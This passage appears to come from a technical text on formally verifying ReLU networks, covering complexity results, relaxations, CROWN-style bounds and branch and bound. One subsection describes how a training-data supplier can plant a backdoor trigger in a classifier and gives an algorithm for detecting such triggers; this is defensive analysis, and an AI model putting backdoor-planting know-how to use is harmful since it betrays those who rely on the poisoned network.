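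- **Equivalence:** compare g with a network that always outputs 0.
- **Non-interference:** declare all inputs secret. The output is then independent of the secret only if g is constant.
- **Monotonicity:** add an input t between 0 and 1 and output ReLU(g − t). If g is always 0, so is this output. If g equals some c > 0 at an input, raising t from 0 to c lowers the output from c to 0.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** add a protected input t and build a two-class classifier that always chooses class 2 if g is always 0. Where g = 1, switching t from 1 to 0 changes the class from 1 to 2.

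In terms of complexity classes, these properties are therefore no harder than a bound on one output. They may still take longer to check, because a polynomial translation may enlarge the problem.

Similar results hold for rules extracted from a network. People extract such rules to describe a network's behaviour in readable form, and then need to know whether the network really obeys them. Wurm summarises an earlier classification of four kinds:

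- propositional rules
- oblique rules
- M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N conditions to hold
- monotonicity rules

Checking whether a ReLU network obeys a rule is co-NP-complete for all four kinds of rule. Checking whether a set of rules is consistent, or whether it is exhaustive, can be done in polynomial time for monotonicity rules but is co-NP-hard for the other three kinds. A more readable rule language therefore does not make the network easier to check, although it can make it easier to check the rules against each other.

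### What makes an instance easy

Without ReLU units, the violation query is a linear program (or one per alternative, if it contains an "or"), so it can be solved in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange extend this result to networks whose number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, since this also limits the number of patterns.

Their result is stated in terms of all ReLU units, but only unstable ones need a case distinction. If bounds prove that all but u units are stable in the region, the query can be answered by solving at most 2^u linear programs. For u = 20 that is about a million, however many stable units the network has. The bounds have to come from a fast method such as interval arithmetic, because deciding exactly whether a unit is unstable is a violation query for the part of the network before it. Interval arithmetic can miss stable units, which then count towards u.

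Some queries need no case distinctions even though their units are unstable. Suppose all weights after the first layer are non-negative and the query is for a low output. The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z then suffice for each unit. An h that is too large can only raise the output, so the network's true output at the same input is at least as low. In the example network, these constraints give y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1. Averaging the two proves y ≥ x1 without any cases. The constraints do not suffice for high outputs, such as y > 2, because they put no upper bound on h.

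#### Few inputs

The 3-SAT construction uses one input per variable, so its networks need more and more inputs. With few inputs, a network with one hidden layer has far fewer activation patterns than 2^k. The boundary between "on" and "off" is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. A set of k hyperplanes divides a d-dimensional space into at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + ... + C(k, d)

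regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k. For the example network, with k = 2 and d = 2, this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the four triangles from the first section. For 50 units the limit depends strongly on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Most regions for 50 units in one layer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 50 or more | 2^50, about 1.1·10^15 |

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, turn this into an algorithm that lists the regions and solves linear programs in each. They assume that the input region and the safe set are both bounded, full-dimensional polyhedra, and they keep both sets and the numbers of inputs and outputs fixed. For a network with d inputs, k ReLU units in one hidden layer and m outputs, the running time is at most proportional to

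c_out · m · d² · k^(d+2) / d!

times the cost of a linear program with d variables and k + c_in constraints. Here c_in and c_out are the numbers of inequalities that define the two sets. For fixed d this is polynomial in k, but the exponent d + 2 grows with the number of inputs. With 5 inputs the factor is k^7, while with the 784 pixels of a small image it is k^786. The result is therefore consistent with the hardness of networks with one hidden layer, which requires a growing number of inputs.

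Their second result concerns two-level lattice networks, which start with N linear functions of the inputs, take the minimum within each of M groups of them, and output the largest of these minima. The example network can be written this way with one function per group, since y is the maximum of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. In any region where the order of the N functions stays the same, the lattice selects the same function, so it is enough to divide the input space along the hyperplanes where two functions are equal. There are at most N(N − 1)/2 of these per output. The bound has the factor M·N^(2d+3), which is again polynomial for a fixed number of inputs.

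Every continuous piecewise linear function has a lattice form, so one can verify a deep ReLU network by converting it to a lattice first. Ferlez and Shoukry warn that this conversion can take a lot of computation. Some deep networks compute a number of distinct linear functions that is exponential in their size, and the lattice must contain each one.

#### Few inputs but many layers

Depth also weakens the benefit of having few inputs, because each layer can divide every region left by the layer before it. An ACAS Xu network, with 5 inputs and six layers of 50 units, has at most 2,369,936^6 regions, or about 2·10^38. That is far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable patterns, but still too many to list. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the limit is polynomial in layer width.

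If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with one input. The idea is to store all the truth values of a 3-SAT formula in the binary digits of a single number r between 0 and 1. For n variables, one layer can read the first digit as

b = ReLU(2^n·(r − 0.5) + 1) − ReLU(2^n·(r − 0.5))

and pass on 2r − b, which moves the next digit into first place. For n = 3 and r = 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, the network reads 1, then 0, then 1. If r lies just below 0.5, b can take a value between 0 and 1, but the components from the 3-SAT proof exclude this. The clause units then work as before. The network needs a number of units proportional to n + m, and although the weight 2^n is large, writing it down takes only about n bits.

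### What the hardness means for trained networks

If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every query, whatever encoding or solver it uses. Developers must either accept that some queries will run for a very long time or end in "unknown", or restrict the networks and properties that the verifier accepts. Wurm considers the second option reasonable for monotonicity, since a network can be monotone by construction.

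The theorem applies to an infinite family of queries, and the hard ones in the proof encode logical formulas, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Trained networks may be much easier, and for some queries they clearly are. With tight bounds, for example, verifying the digit classifier of Tjeng and colleagues took only about two subproblems per query on average. The same gap between theory and practice exists for 3-SAT, where solvers routinely handle very large formulas from industry.

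No theorem shows that trained networks are easy to verify, and the known hardness results make one based on the architecture alone unlikely. Sälzer and Lange conclude that useful classes of networks and specifications with polynomial-time verification are unlikely to exist. That seems too pessimistic for small controllers, since a network with two inputs and one hidden layer is useful and falls within Ferlez and Shoukry's bound. Sälzer and Lange's conclusion is more convincing for image classifiers, which have hundreds of inputs. Any guarantee for those would probably also have to assume something about the region, such as that few units are unstable on it.

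*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that small random changes to a network's weights do not, in general, reduce the expected time of exact verification to polynomial. The hardness therefore does not come only from exact weights such as 1 and 0.5. The result assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems in polynomial time, a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programs can take exponential time on specially built problems, but its expected time becomes polynomial after small random changes to the numbers.

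In this model, an adversary chooses the network, then independent Gaussian noise changes every weight and bias, and the results are clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded. No sound and complete verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits and the inverse of the noise level for every starting network. The proof represents each clause with four ReLU units, and the output gap that decides the query grows in proportion to the number of clauses m. Such a gap remains after the combined noise with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), which is above 99 per cent for 40 clauses.

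The adversary still picks the starting network, so the result does not show that trained networks are hard to verify. It does rule out one reason they might be easier, which is that their weights are irregular numbers instead of the neat values in a hardness proof. If they are easier to verify, the reason must be something else that training produces.

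## Properties that do not reduce to one linear constraint problem

Some requirements resemble universal linear safety properties but fall outside the definition. Four questions help to recognise them before anyone writes a query:

1. Are all the quantifiers "for all"?
2. Are the unknowns inputs, with every weight a known constant?
3. Is every condition linear, and does every layer consist of finitely many linear pieces?
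4. Is the number of network runs fixed in advance?

If every answer is yes, the reduction applies. If one is no, there is often still a way to get a useful guarantee:

| Requirement | Fails question | What one can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Every output in a range occurs | 1 | Supply a rule that picks the input, then verify the rule |
| No trigger forces a class | 1 | Alternate between proposing triggers and verifying them |
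| At most 1 per cent of inputs are unsafe | 1 | Verify a region that holds 99 per cent of the probability |
| The network is safe despite errors in its weights | 2 | Give each weight an interval |
| The network is safe within a Euclidean ball | 3 | Solve a convex program for each activation pattern |
| The network has sigmoid or tanh units | 3 | Enclose each curve between straight lines |
| A control loop stays safe forever | 4 | Find a set of safe states that the loop never leaves |

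### "For all" combined with "there exists"

The example network produces every output between 0 and 2 somewhere in the square. This claim has two quantifiers: for every such y, there is an input that gives y. Bollig sets the general version, surjectivity, as an exercise together with injectivity, which means that different inputs never share an output. Injectivity needs only "for all", so the two-copy encoding can handle it. (The example network isn't injective, since y = 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1.)

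A counterexample to surjectivity is an output value that no input produces. Running the network cannot confirm that a proposed value, such as 1.3, is a counterexample, because one has to show that no input produces it, which is itself a verification problem. One search for a solution of linear constraints is therefore not enough.

An algorithm can still decide such claims. Bollig translates every formula about ReLU networks, with quantifiers in any order, into linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities over the real numbers. The decision method writes each real number as an infinite string of binary digits and places the strings for several variables on parallel tracks. It then builds a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite strings, to accept exactly the values that make the formula true:

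- For an addition, the automaton checks the digits one by one and keeps track of the carry.
- For "or", it combines two automata.
- For "not", it builds an automaton that accepts the opposite set.
- For "there exists x", it erases the track of x.

Once every variable has a quantifier, no tracks remain, and the claim is true if the automaton accepts anything. The step for "not" can enlarge the automaton exponentially, and "for all" uses that step twice because it means "not, there exists, not". The method proves that the problem is decidable, but it is not practical for checking large networks.

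The polynomial hierarchy classifies such problems by how often the quantifiers alternate. NP and co-NP form its first level. The second level contains questions of the form "there exists a, such that for all b" and "for all a, there exists b", where a and b are short and the condition on them is easy to check. Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k. Wurm applies this theorem to networks. The inputs determine the values of the hidden units, so the variables for those units can join the inputs' block instead of adding a new one. Surjectivity is therefore at most a second-level problem.

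One can often remove "there exists" by supplying a rule for choosing the values. For the example network, the rule "take x1 = t/2 and x2 = 0" turns the claim into "for all t between 0 and 2, the output at (t/2, 0) is t". An ordinary verifier can prove this, and the original claim follows. If the proof fails, a different rule might still work. A true claim in linear real arithmetic always has a piecewise linear rule, but it may need very many pieces.

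### Inputs that all have a misclassified neighbour

If attacks succeed on every image in a test set, the classifier may not be robust anywhere. Wurm formalises this as the claim that, for every input in the region, some input within distance ε gets a different class. Deciding whether this claim holds is a problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but it is not known whether the problem is complete for that level.

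One robust input is enough to refute the claim. The example classifier is robust at (0.5, 0.4) with maximum-norm radius 0.3, so the claim is false for ε = 0.3. In general, one picks an input that seems likely to be robust and checks it with an ordinary local robustness query.

To prove the claim, one can divide the region into small boxes. If a point of class 1 and a point of class 2 both lie within ε of every input in a box, then each of those inputs has a neighbour of a different class. In the example classifier, the points (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1) meet this condition for the box 0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6, −0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.1 at ε = 0.2. This method needs no solver, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

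### Backdoor triggers

Someone who supplies training data can plant a backdoor that makes the network output a chosen class when an image carries a particular patch, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. A network has a trigger if there exists a patch such that, for all images carrying it, the network outputs the chosen class.

Wurm proves that deciding whether a trigger exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the patch values come from a finite set, such as the 256 grey levels of a pixel. A robustness verifier solves first-level problems. If a polynomial number of calls to one could always decide whether a trigger exists, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, and most researchers think it does not.

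An exponential number of calls is enough, since one can verify every patch in turn. A patch of 3 by 3 black or white pixels has only 512 versions. With 256 grey levels it has 256^9, or about 5·10^21. The following loop usually avoids trying them all:

1. Start with an empty list of inputs.
2. Search for a patch that forces the class on every input in the list. This is a single constraint problem, with one copy of the network per listed input.
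3. If there is no such patch, the network has no trigger. Otherwise, ask a verifier whether the patch forces the class on all inputs.
4. If it does, the patch is a trigger. If not, add the verifier's counterexample to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose the patch in the example classifier is the input x2, its permitted values are −1 and 1, and the chosen class is 1. The search might first propose x2 = −1. The verifier then finds x1 = 0, where the scores are 0 and 1 and class 2 wins. With this input in the list, only x2 = 1 remains. For this patch the scores are x1 + 1 and 0, and ties go to the lower-numbered class, so class 1 wins for every x1 and x2 = 1 is a trigger. Each round rules out at least one patch, so the loop always ends, although the theorem suggests that it must sometimes take a very long time.

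For patches with arbitrary real values, the problem still lies in the second level, but it is not known whether it is complete. Wurm's hardness proof represents true and false by the pixel values 1 and 0. A real-valued patch can also use 0.5, which makes a variable and its negation both count as false, so the proof no longer works. Wurm suggests that this may explain why scanners that search over continuous patches often reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. The supporting example is a formula with one variable, so the explanation is still a conjecture for trained networks.

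### Uncertain weights

Weights can change after training because radiation or an attacker may flip bits in memory, and analog chips never store a weight exactly. We may therefore want the network to stay safe for all weights within some tolerance. The weights are then unknowns too, so the constraints contain products of two unknowns, such as a weight w times a neuron's output h. These products are called bilinear because they become linear once either factor is fixed.

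Ordinary verification of a network without activation functions is a linear program. Wurm's Theorem 6.4 shows that if the weights may vary within intervals, deciding whether some choice of weights and inputs gives an unsafe output becomes complete for ∃ℝ. This class contains the problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP and is probably larger, in which case no MILP of polynomial size can express the question.

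The proof encodes the equation a·b = 1. The network's only input is fixed at 1, and the weights a and b feed two units, which output a and b. A third weight q appears on two connections:

- From the input to a new unit, which outputs q.
- From the unit that outputs a to another new unit, which outputs q·a.

The unsafe set requires the first new unit to equal b and the second to equal 1, so q = b and a·b = 1. For example, a = 0.8 and b = q = 1.25 satisfy both conditions. Equations of the form a + b = c are already linear conditions on the outputs. Systems of equations of the forms a·b = 1 and a + b = c, with each variable confined to an interval, are known to be as hard as general polynomial systems.

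The problem remains hard with smaller tolerances, since the theorem still holds when the width of every interval shrinks like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of parameters. But the theorem requires one parameter that the network uses twice. This condition is realistic for convolutional layers, which reuse their weights at many positions, but a fully connected layer uses each weight for only one connection.

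#### When each weight appears only once

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, give an exact encoding for networks in which each weight has its own interval. (A Bayesian neural network draws its weights at random, and the method proves safety for all draws within the intervals. The operator then rejects draws outside them.) For a weight w between a and b and a hidden value h ≥ 0, the product p = w·h satisfies

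a·h ≤ p ≤ b·h

These inequalities are linear because a and b are constants. They are also exact when h is nonnegative, as it always is after a ReLU. If h is positive, every p in this range equals w·h for the permitted weight w = p/h, and if h is 0, both bounds are 0, so p must be 0. Network inputs can be negative, which swaps the two bounds, so the encoding splits each input into its positive and negative parts. This adds a case distinction per input.

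As an example, let every weight in the example network deviate by up to 0.1. Where x1 and x2 are both non-negative, the constraints are:

- 0.9·x1 + 0.9·x2 ≤ z1 ≤ 1.1·x1 + 1.1·x2
- 0.9·x1 − 1.1·x2 ≤ z2 ≤ 1.1·x1 − 0.9·x2
- 0.9·(h1 + h2) ≤ y ≤ 1.1·(h1 + h2)

If both units are on, h1 + h2 is at most 2.2·x1 + 0.2·x2, which is at most 2.4, so y is at most 1.1·2.4 = 2.64. The other cases give no higher value. The maximum over the square therefore rises from 2 to 2.64, and some permitted network reaches that value at (1, 1).

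Wurm leaves open whether the fault problem is still ∃ℝ-hard when the network reads each parameter only once. The encoding shows that it is not, unless NP = ∃ℝ. Each unknown weight occurs in a single product, so one can replace that product with the two inequalities independently of the others. The result is a system of linear constraints with two cases per ReLU unit and two per value of unknown sign. Its size is linear in the size of the network, so the problem is in NP.

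If the network uses a weight more than once, the same inequalities give a relaxation. For example, if two connections share a weight between 0.5 and 2 and both carry the value 1, their products are always equal, but the inequalities allow one to be 0.5 and the other 2. Splitting the weight's interval into smaller pieces reduces the error.

Two-copy properties have the same difficulty even in fully connected networks, since both copies must use the same weights. The network y = w·x, with w between 0.9 and 1.1, is monotone for every permitted w. If the encoding gives each copy its own w, it reports a false violation. With x = 1 and w = 1.1 in the first copy, and x′ = 1.05 and w′ = 0.9 in the second, the output falls from 1.1 to 0.945.

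Repairing a network adds a second quantifier, because there must exist a small change to the weights that makes the output safe for all inputs. If the new weights come from a finite grid, Wurm places repair in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If they can be any real numbers, the known upper bound is a harder class, one level above ∃ℝ. In practice, people propose a repaired network and then verify it with its weights fixed, which is an ordinary query.

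### Euclidean distances

A Euclidean ball is convex but not a polyhedron. For each activation pattern, the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs still form a polyhedron. Minimising the squared distance from the centre of the ball to a point in this polyhedron is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time. The property fails if the smallest distance over all patterns is at most the radius.

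The earlier claim was that y1 stays above 0.1 near (0.5, 0.4). In Euclidean distance, the closest violating point is (0.1, 0), at a squared distance of 0.32. The claim therefore holds for Euclidean radii below about 0.57, which lies between the limits of 0.4 for the maximum norm and 0.8 for the 1-norm.

A user whose solver accepts only linear constraints can verify the property on the box around the ball instead. This is sound but can be far too strict in high dimensions, because the box's corners lie far outside the ball. For a 28 by 28 pixel image and a ball of radius r, they are at distance 28r from the centre.

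A violation query for two inputs *more* than a given distance apart is harder, because the points outside a ball do not form a convex set. The privacy property mentioned earlier, which Wurm calls inversion resistance, leads to such a query. It requires any two inputs whose outputs lie in a given set to be at most δ apart. In the example network, the inputs with y = 2 form the edge x1 = 1, so an observer who sees y = 2 learns x1 exactly but nothing about x2. Two such inputs can be up to 2 apart.

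The inputs furthest apart in that example, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are corners of the set. In general, if the set is bounded, fixing the activation patterns of both copies restricts the pairs of inputs to a polyhedron, and a convex function such as distance reaches its maximum at one of its corners. A corner's coordinates take few bits to write, so when the property fails, the patterns and a corner form a short witness. The property therefore stays in co-NP, although finding the right corner can be hard even for a fixed pattern.

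A quadratic condition complicates the problem less than uncertain weights do, because it is the only nonlinear condition and it applies after all the linear ones. With uncertain weights, products inside the network feed into further products, so a deep network can build up polynomials of high degree.

### Sigmoid and tanh units

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the similar function tanh contain exponentials. Tarski showed that the theory of real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable and asked whether it remains decidable when the exponential function is added. This question is still open. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* proves that a sound and complete algorithm for verifying all networks with these activation functions exists if and only if the answer is yes, so nobody knows whether such an algorithm is possible.

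*Verisig* (2018) proves that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. For deeper networks, it argues for a weaker guarantee, δ-decidability, which means that an algorithm can decide a version of the problem whose constraints are loosened by a small number δ. If the loosened constraints have no solution, the property holds. If they have one, it may be a real counterexample or may exist only because of the loosening.

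With a linear solver, one encloses the curve between straight lines. For z between 0 and 2, the sigmoid bends downwards, so it lies above the line joining its endpoints and below its tangent at z = 1:

0.5 + 0.190·z ≤ sigmoid(z) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197·z

The gap between the lines is less than 0.05. Cutting the interval in half and drawing new lines in each half reduces the gap to roughly a quarter but adds one case distinction. The coefficients must be rounded outwards so that the true curve stays between the lines, and the result is still only a relaxation.

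### Probabilities and proportions

A universal property is false whether one input violates it or half of them do. In the example network, y ≤ 1.5 and y ≤ 1.99 are both false, but about 14 per cent of the inputs in the square violate the first and 0.25 per cent violate the second.

Computing the exact proportion means adding up the volumes of the unsafe polyhedra for all activation patterns. This is easy for four triangles but infeasible for large networks, since even the volume of a single polyhedron is hard to compute in high dimensions. Wurm expects, but does not prove, that the counting versions of first-level problems are complete for #P, the class of problems that count witnesses instead of asking whether one exists.

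Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, use verification to find a lower bound on the probability that a network's output is safe. If a region contains the random input with probability at least p, and the network is safe throughout the region, then the output is safe with probability at least p. They use ellipsoids and relax the problem to a semidefinite program, a convex generalisation of a linear program. The argument holds for any region that contains the input with probability at least p, so using a box instead of an ellipsoid keeps the query linear.

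Suppose the example network's inputs are independent and normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 0.1. With probability 0.99, both inputs lie in the box between −0.281 and 0.281. Inside this box, y is at most 0.562, so y ≤ 0.562 holds with probability at least 0.99. The true probability is higher, about 0.997, because many inputs outside the box also satisfy y ≤ 0.562.

The bound depends on how much one knows about the distribution. For two normally distributed inputs, an ellipse with a radius of 3.03 standard deviations contains 99 per cent of the probability. If one knows only the means and covariances, the general formula used by Fazlyab and colleagues gives a radius of 14.1 standard deviations. The network may well be unsafe somewhere in such a large region.

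Random testing gives statistical evidence with less computation. If 3,000 independent random inputs produce no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Lechner and colleagues object that even a 99.9 per cent guarantee is too weak for autonomous vehicles if millions are on the road. Both methods also assume that the inputs in operation follow the stated distribution, which fails when an attacker chooses them.

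### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence and feeds part of its output back in at each step. For sequences of fixed length T, one can chain T copies of the network, each taking its state from the copy before. The result is an ordinary feed-forward network with T times as many units, so the reduction applies.

If the sequence may have any length, no algorithm can answer every question about the network. Bollig's notes present this as the undecidability of the emptiness problem, which asks whether a recurrent network accepts any sequence. The digit trick from the previous section, which reads and removes the first binary digit of a number r, helps explain why. The reverse operation, (r + b)/2, adds a new digit b at the front. With a suitable encoding, two such numbers can act as the tape of a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer. An algorithm that could decide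 whether the network ever produces a certain output could then decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible. The argument relies on exact numbers with unlimited digits.

### Control loops

A controller's output changes the state of a machine, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. If the machine's behaviour is piecewise linear, one can encode T steps in the same way, with T copies of both the network and the equations of motion.

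Requirements over time also reduce to one linear constraint problem if they have a time limit. Bollig gives the example that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it falls back below it in the near future. If "near future" means five steps, a violation is a run that starts at or above the threshold and stays there for all five steps, and a single query can search for one. Without a time limit, the query would have to search for an infinite run.

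For safety over unlimited time, one can look for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. It contains every initial state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. If the current state is in the set, the next state is too.

The loop then starts in the set and stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. If the set and the machine's behaviour have linear descriptions, each condition is a universal linear safety property, and the third involves only one step.

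Suppose the example network controls x1, with x2 constant, and each step replaces x1 by x1 − y/2. The system may start anywhere in the square, and x1 must never exceed 1. The square itself is an invariant:

| Current state | Next x1 | Range of next x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right triangle | 0 | 0 |
| Top | (x1 − x2)/2 | −1 to 0 |
| Bottom | (x1 + x2)/2 | −1 to 0 |
| Left | x1 | −1 to 0 |

Four cases prove safety forever. Encoding ten steps would need 20 ReLU units and prove safety for only ten steps.

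Finding an invariant is usually the difficult part. The set of all safe states often fails the third condition, since a car can be a safe distance from an obstacle but moving too fast to stop. Lechner and colleagues train a second network to mark the states that belong to the invariant. A solver checks the three conditions, and any counterexample becomes new training data. They tested this on two versions of the controller for each of three tasks, which were stabilising a linear system, balancing a pendulum and avoiding a collision. The method found an invariant for only one of the six controllers without retraining on counterexamples, but with retraining and additional simulated runs it found one for all six, in 40 to 877 seconds.

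Their algorithm returns "unsafe" when it runs out of time, but this means only that it found no invariant. The pendulum result also concerns a piecewise linear approximation of the equations of motion. Transferring the proof to a real pendulum would require bounding the approximation error and including it in the third condition.

### Requirements without a formula

"If the image shows a stop sign, the car brakes" has the form of a universal property, but there is no formula for its input region, the set of images that show a stop sign, just as there is none for the pictures of dogs in the first section. Solvers and complexity results cannot supply that region.

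One substitute is to verify small regions around images that people have labelled, which has the limits described in the section on writing properties. Another is to let a second network define the region, as in "whenever network M detects a stop sign, the controller brakes". If M and the controller are both ReLU networks, this is an ordinary property of two networks, but the proof does not cover stop signs that M misses.

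Engineers can also divide the system at a point where the quantities have a physical meaning. For example, they can assume that the vision system estimates the distance to the sign to within half a metre, and prove that the controller stops the vehicle in time for every error up to that size. The assumption needs separate evidence, typically from tests on recorded drives.

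## Solving the constraint problem

A modern verifier rarely hands the complete constraint system to a general-purpose solver. It tries fast methods first and keeps the slow ones for queries that remain open:

1. Search for a counterexample with a gradient attack. If the attack finds one, the property is false and the work ends.
2. Bound every unit, and then the output, over the input region.
3. If these bounds are too loose, use a tighter relaxation.
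4. If the relaxation still allows a violation, split the query into cases and return to step 2 in each of them.

Verifying that y ≤ 2.5 for the example network shows what each step contributes. The largest true output is 2, so the property holds, and the verifier has to prove it.

### Gradient attacks

The gradient of a network at an input gives the rate at which the output changes with each input coordinate. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack, uses the gradient to move the input a small step in a direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If the step leaves the input region, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point in the region and continues from there.

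PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1), where both units are on and y = 2·x1, and raises x1 until it reaches the edge x1 = 1. The output there is 2, which refutes y ≤ 1.5 and shows that no valid upper bound can be below 2. The attack finds no counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, but this doesn't prove that the property holds.

The attack never moves if it starts at (−0.5, 0), because both units are off there and the gradient is zero. The same happens throughout the left triangle, which covers a quarter of the square, so attacks start from many random points. The chance that ten random starts all land in that triangle is about one in a million.

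Attacks find most counterexamples in practice. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. But one problem set, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from PGD. SuperSimple found none of these, while α,β-CROWN found 45, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a property holds.

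### Intervals and triangles

Interval arithmetic bounds the two units separately and gives only y ≤ 4, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5.

Ehlers keeps the link between each unit's input and output. For an unstable unit whose sum z lies between l and u, three linear inequalities replace the two cases:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) on a graph of h against z. This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU curve between l and u, so no linear constraints on z and h alone can be tighter.

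In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0.5·z + 1. Adding it up for both units gives

y ≤ 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The relaxation allows y = 3, for instance at (1, 0), where both sums are 1 and each h can be 1.5 instead of 1. The bound has improved from 4 to 3, but it is still too weak to prove the property.

Ehlers gets more out of the same relaxation by adding the violation to it. For each variable, one linear program finds the smallest value that the system still permits, and another finds the largest. With y ≥ 2.5 in the system, y ≤ x1 + 2 forces x1 ≥ 0.5, so z1 and z2 are now at least −0.5. The third inequality becomes h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4, and therefore

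y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This contradicts y ≥ 2.5, which proves the property without case distinctions. However, each round of tightening requires solving two linear programs per variable, or 600 for the weighted sums of the hidden units in an ACAS Xu network. In deep networks, errors also accumulate from layer to layer, and the bounds may stop improving before they produce a contradiction.

### Linear bounds from the output back to the inputs

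The CROWN family of methods obtains similar bounds without solving linear programs. To find an upper bound on the output, it works backwards through the network:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the values h in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each h that has a positive weight with a line above its ReLU curve, and each h that has a negative weight with a line below it.
3. Replace each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network inputs remain.
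4. Find the largest value over the input region. In a box, each input takes its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if it is negative.

In the example, both weights are positive and the upper line is 0.5·z + 1, so the result is again x1 + 2 ≤ 3. Interval arithmetic gave 4 because it let x2 be high for one unit while low for the other, whereas here x2 cancels before we substitute its limits. Each layer takes little more computation than a matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of cases in one batch.

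The line below the curve leaves a choice, since h ≥ a·z holds for every slope a between 0 and 1. Take the claim y ≥ x1, which needs a lower bound on y − x1:

| Slope for both units | Lower bound on y − x1 | Smallest value in the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x1 | −1 |

Only the slope 0.5 proves the claim. α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without risking a false proof. If the bounds on the hidden units stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN also re-optimises the bounds on the hidden units, which can make the final bound tighter than the triangle relaxation's.

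### Splitting on units

Branch and bound picks an unstable unit, creates one case for each of its states and bounds each case separately. If the bound rules out a violation, the case is closed. Otherwise the solver splits it again. For y ≤ 2.5, the search runs as follows:

- z1 ≤ 0: h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, so y ≤ 2. This case is closed.
- z1 ≥ 0: h1 equals z1 and h2 is at most 0.5·z2 + 1, so y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3. This case stays open and needs a split on z2.
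  - z2 ≤ 0: y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.
  - z2 ≥ 0: y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

The proof takes three cases instead of four. The saving grows quickly with the size of the network. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a case that closes after ten splits covers 2^290 activation patterns.

Fixing a unit's state also adds a linear condition on the inputs, and a bound that ignores this condition can be too loose even when no unit is unstable any more. For example, consider the classifier version of the network on the lower half of the square, where x2 ≤ 0 and class 1 never scores higher than class 2. In the case z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0, the difference y1 − y2 equals x1 + x2, and the box alone only shows that this is at most 1. But z2 ≤ 0 means that x1 − x2 is not positive, so subtracting it cannot lower the value:

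y1 − y2 ≤ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 ≤ 0

The β-CROWN algorithm adds multiples of the split conditions in this way during the backward pass and optimises the multipliers along with the slopes.

The order of the splits strongly affects how long the search takes, but not whether the proof is correct. Solvers use heuristics to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, then split the most promising unit. In the example, the two units are symmetric, so either order gives three cases.

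### Splitting on inputs

A verifier can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. Smaller boxes narrow the range of every sum, so some units become stable and the triangles for the others shrink. For y ≤ 2.5, three boxes are enough:

| Box | Upper bound on y from the triangle relaxation |
|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0 | 1.33 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 |

This method never finishes for the property y ≤ 2, which is also true. Any box with the corner (1, 1) contains inputs on both sides of the line x1 = x2, so the second unit is unstable however small the box is, and the bound stays slightly above 2. Splitting on units proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases as before, because the bound in each case is exactly 2. Splitting on inputs therefore works best when the property holds with some margin.

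The number of inputs matters even more. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once gives 32 boxes, while halving each pixel of a 28 by 28 image gives 2^784. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits on inputs for small networks and problems, and on units for larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits on both at once.

### Constraints that link several units

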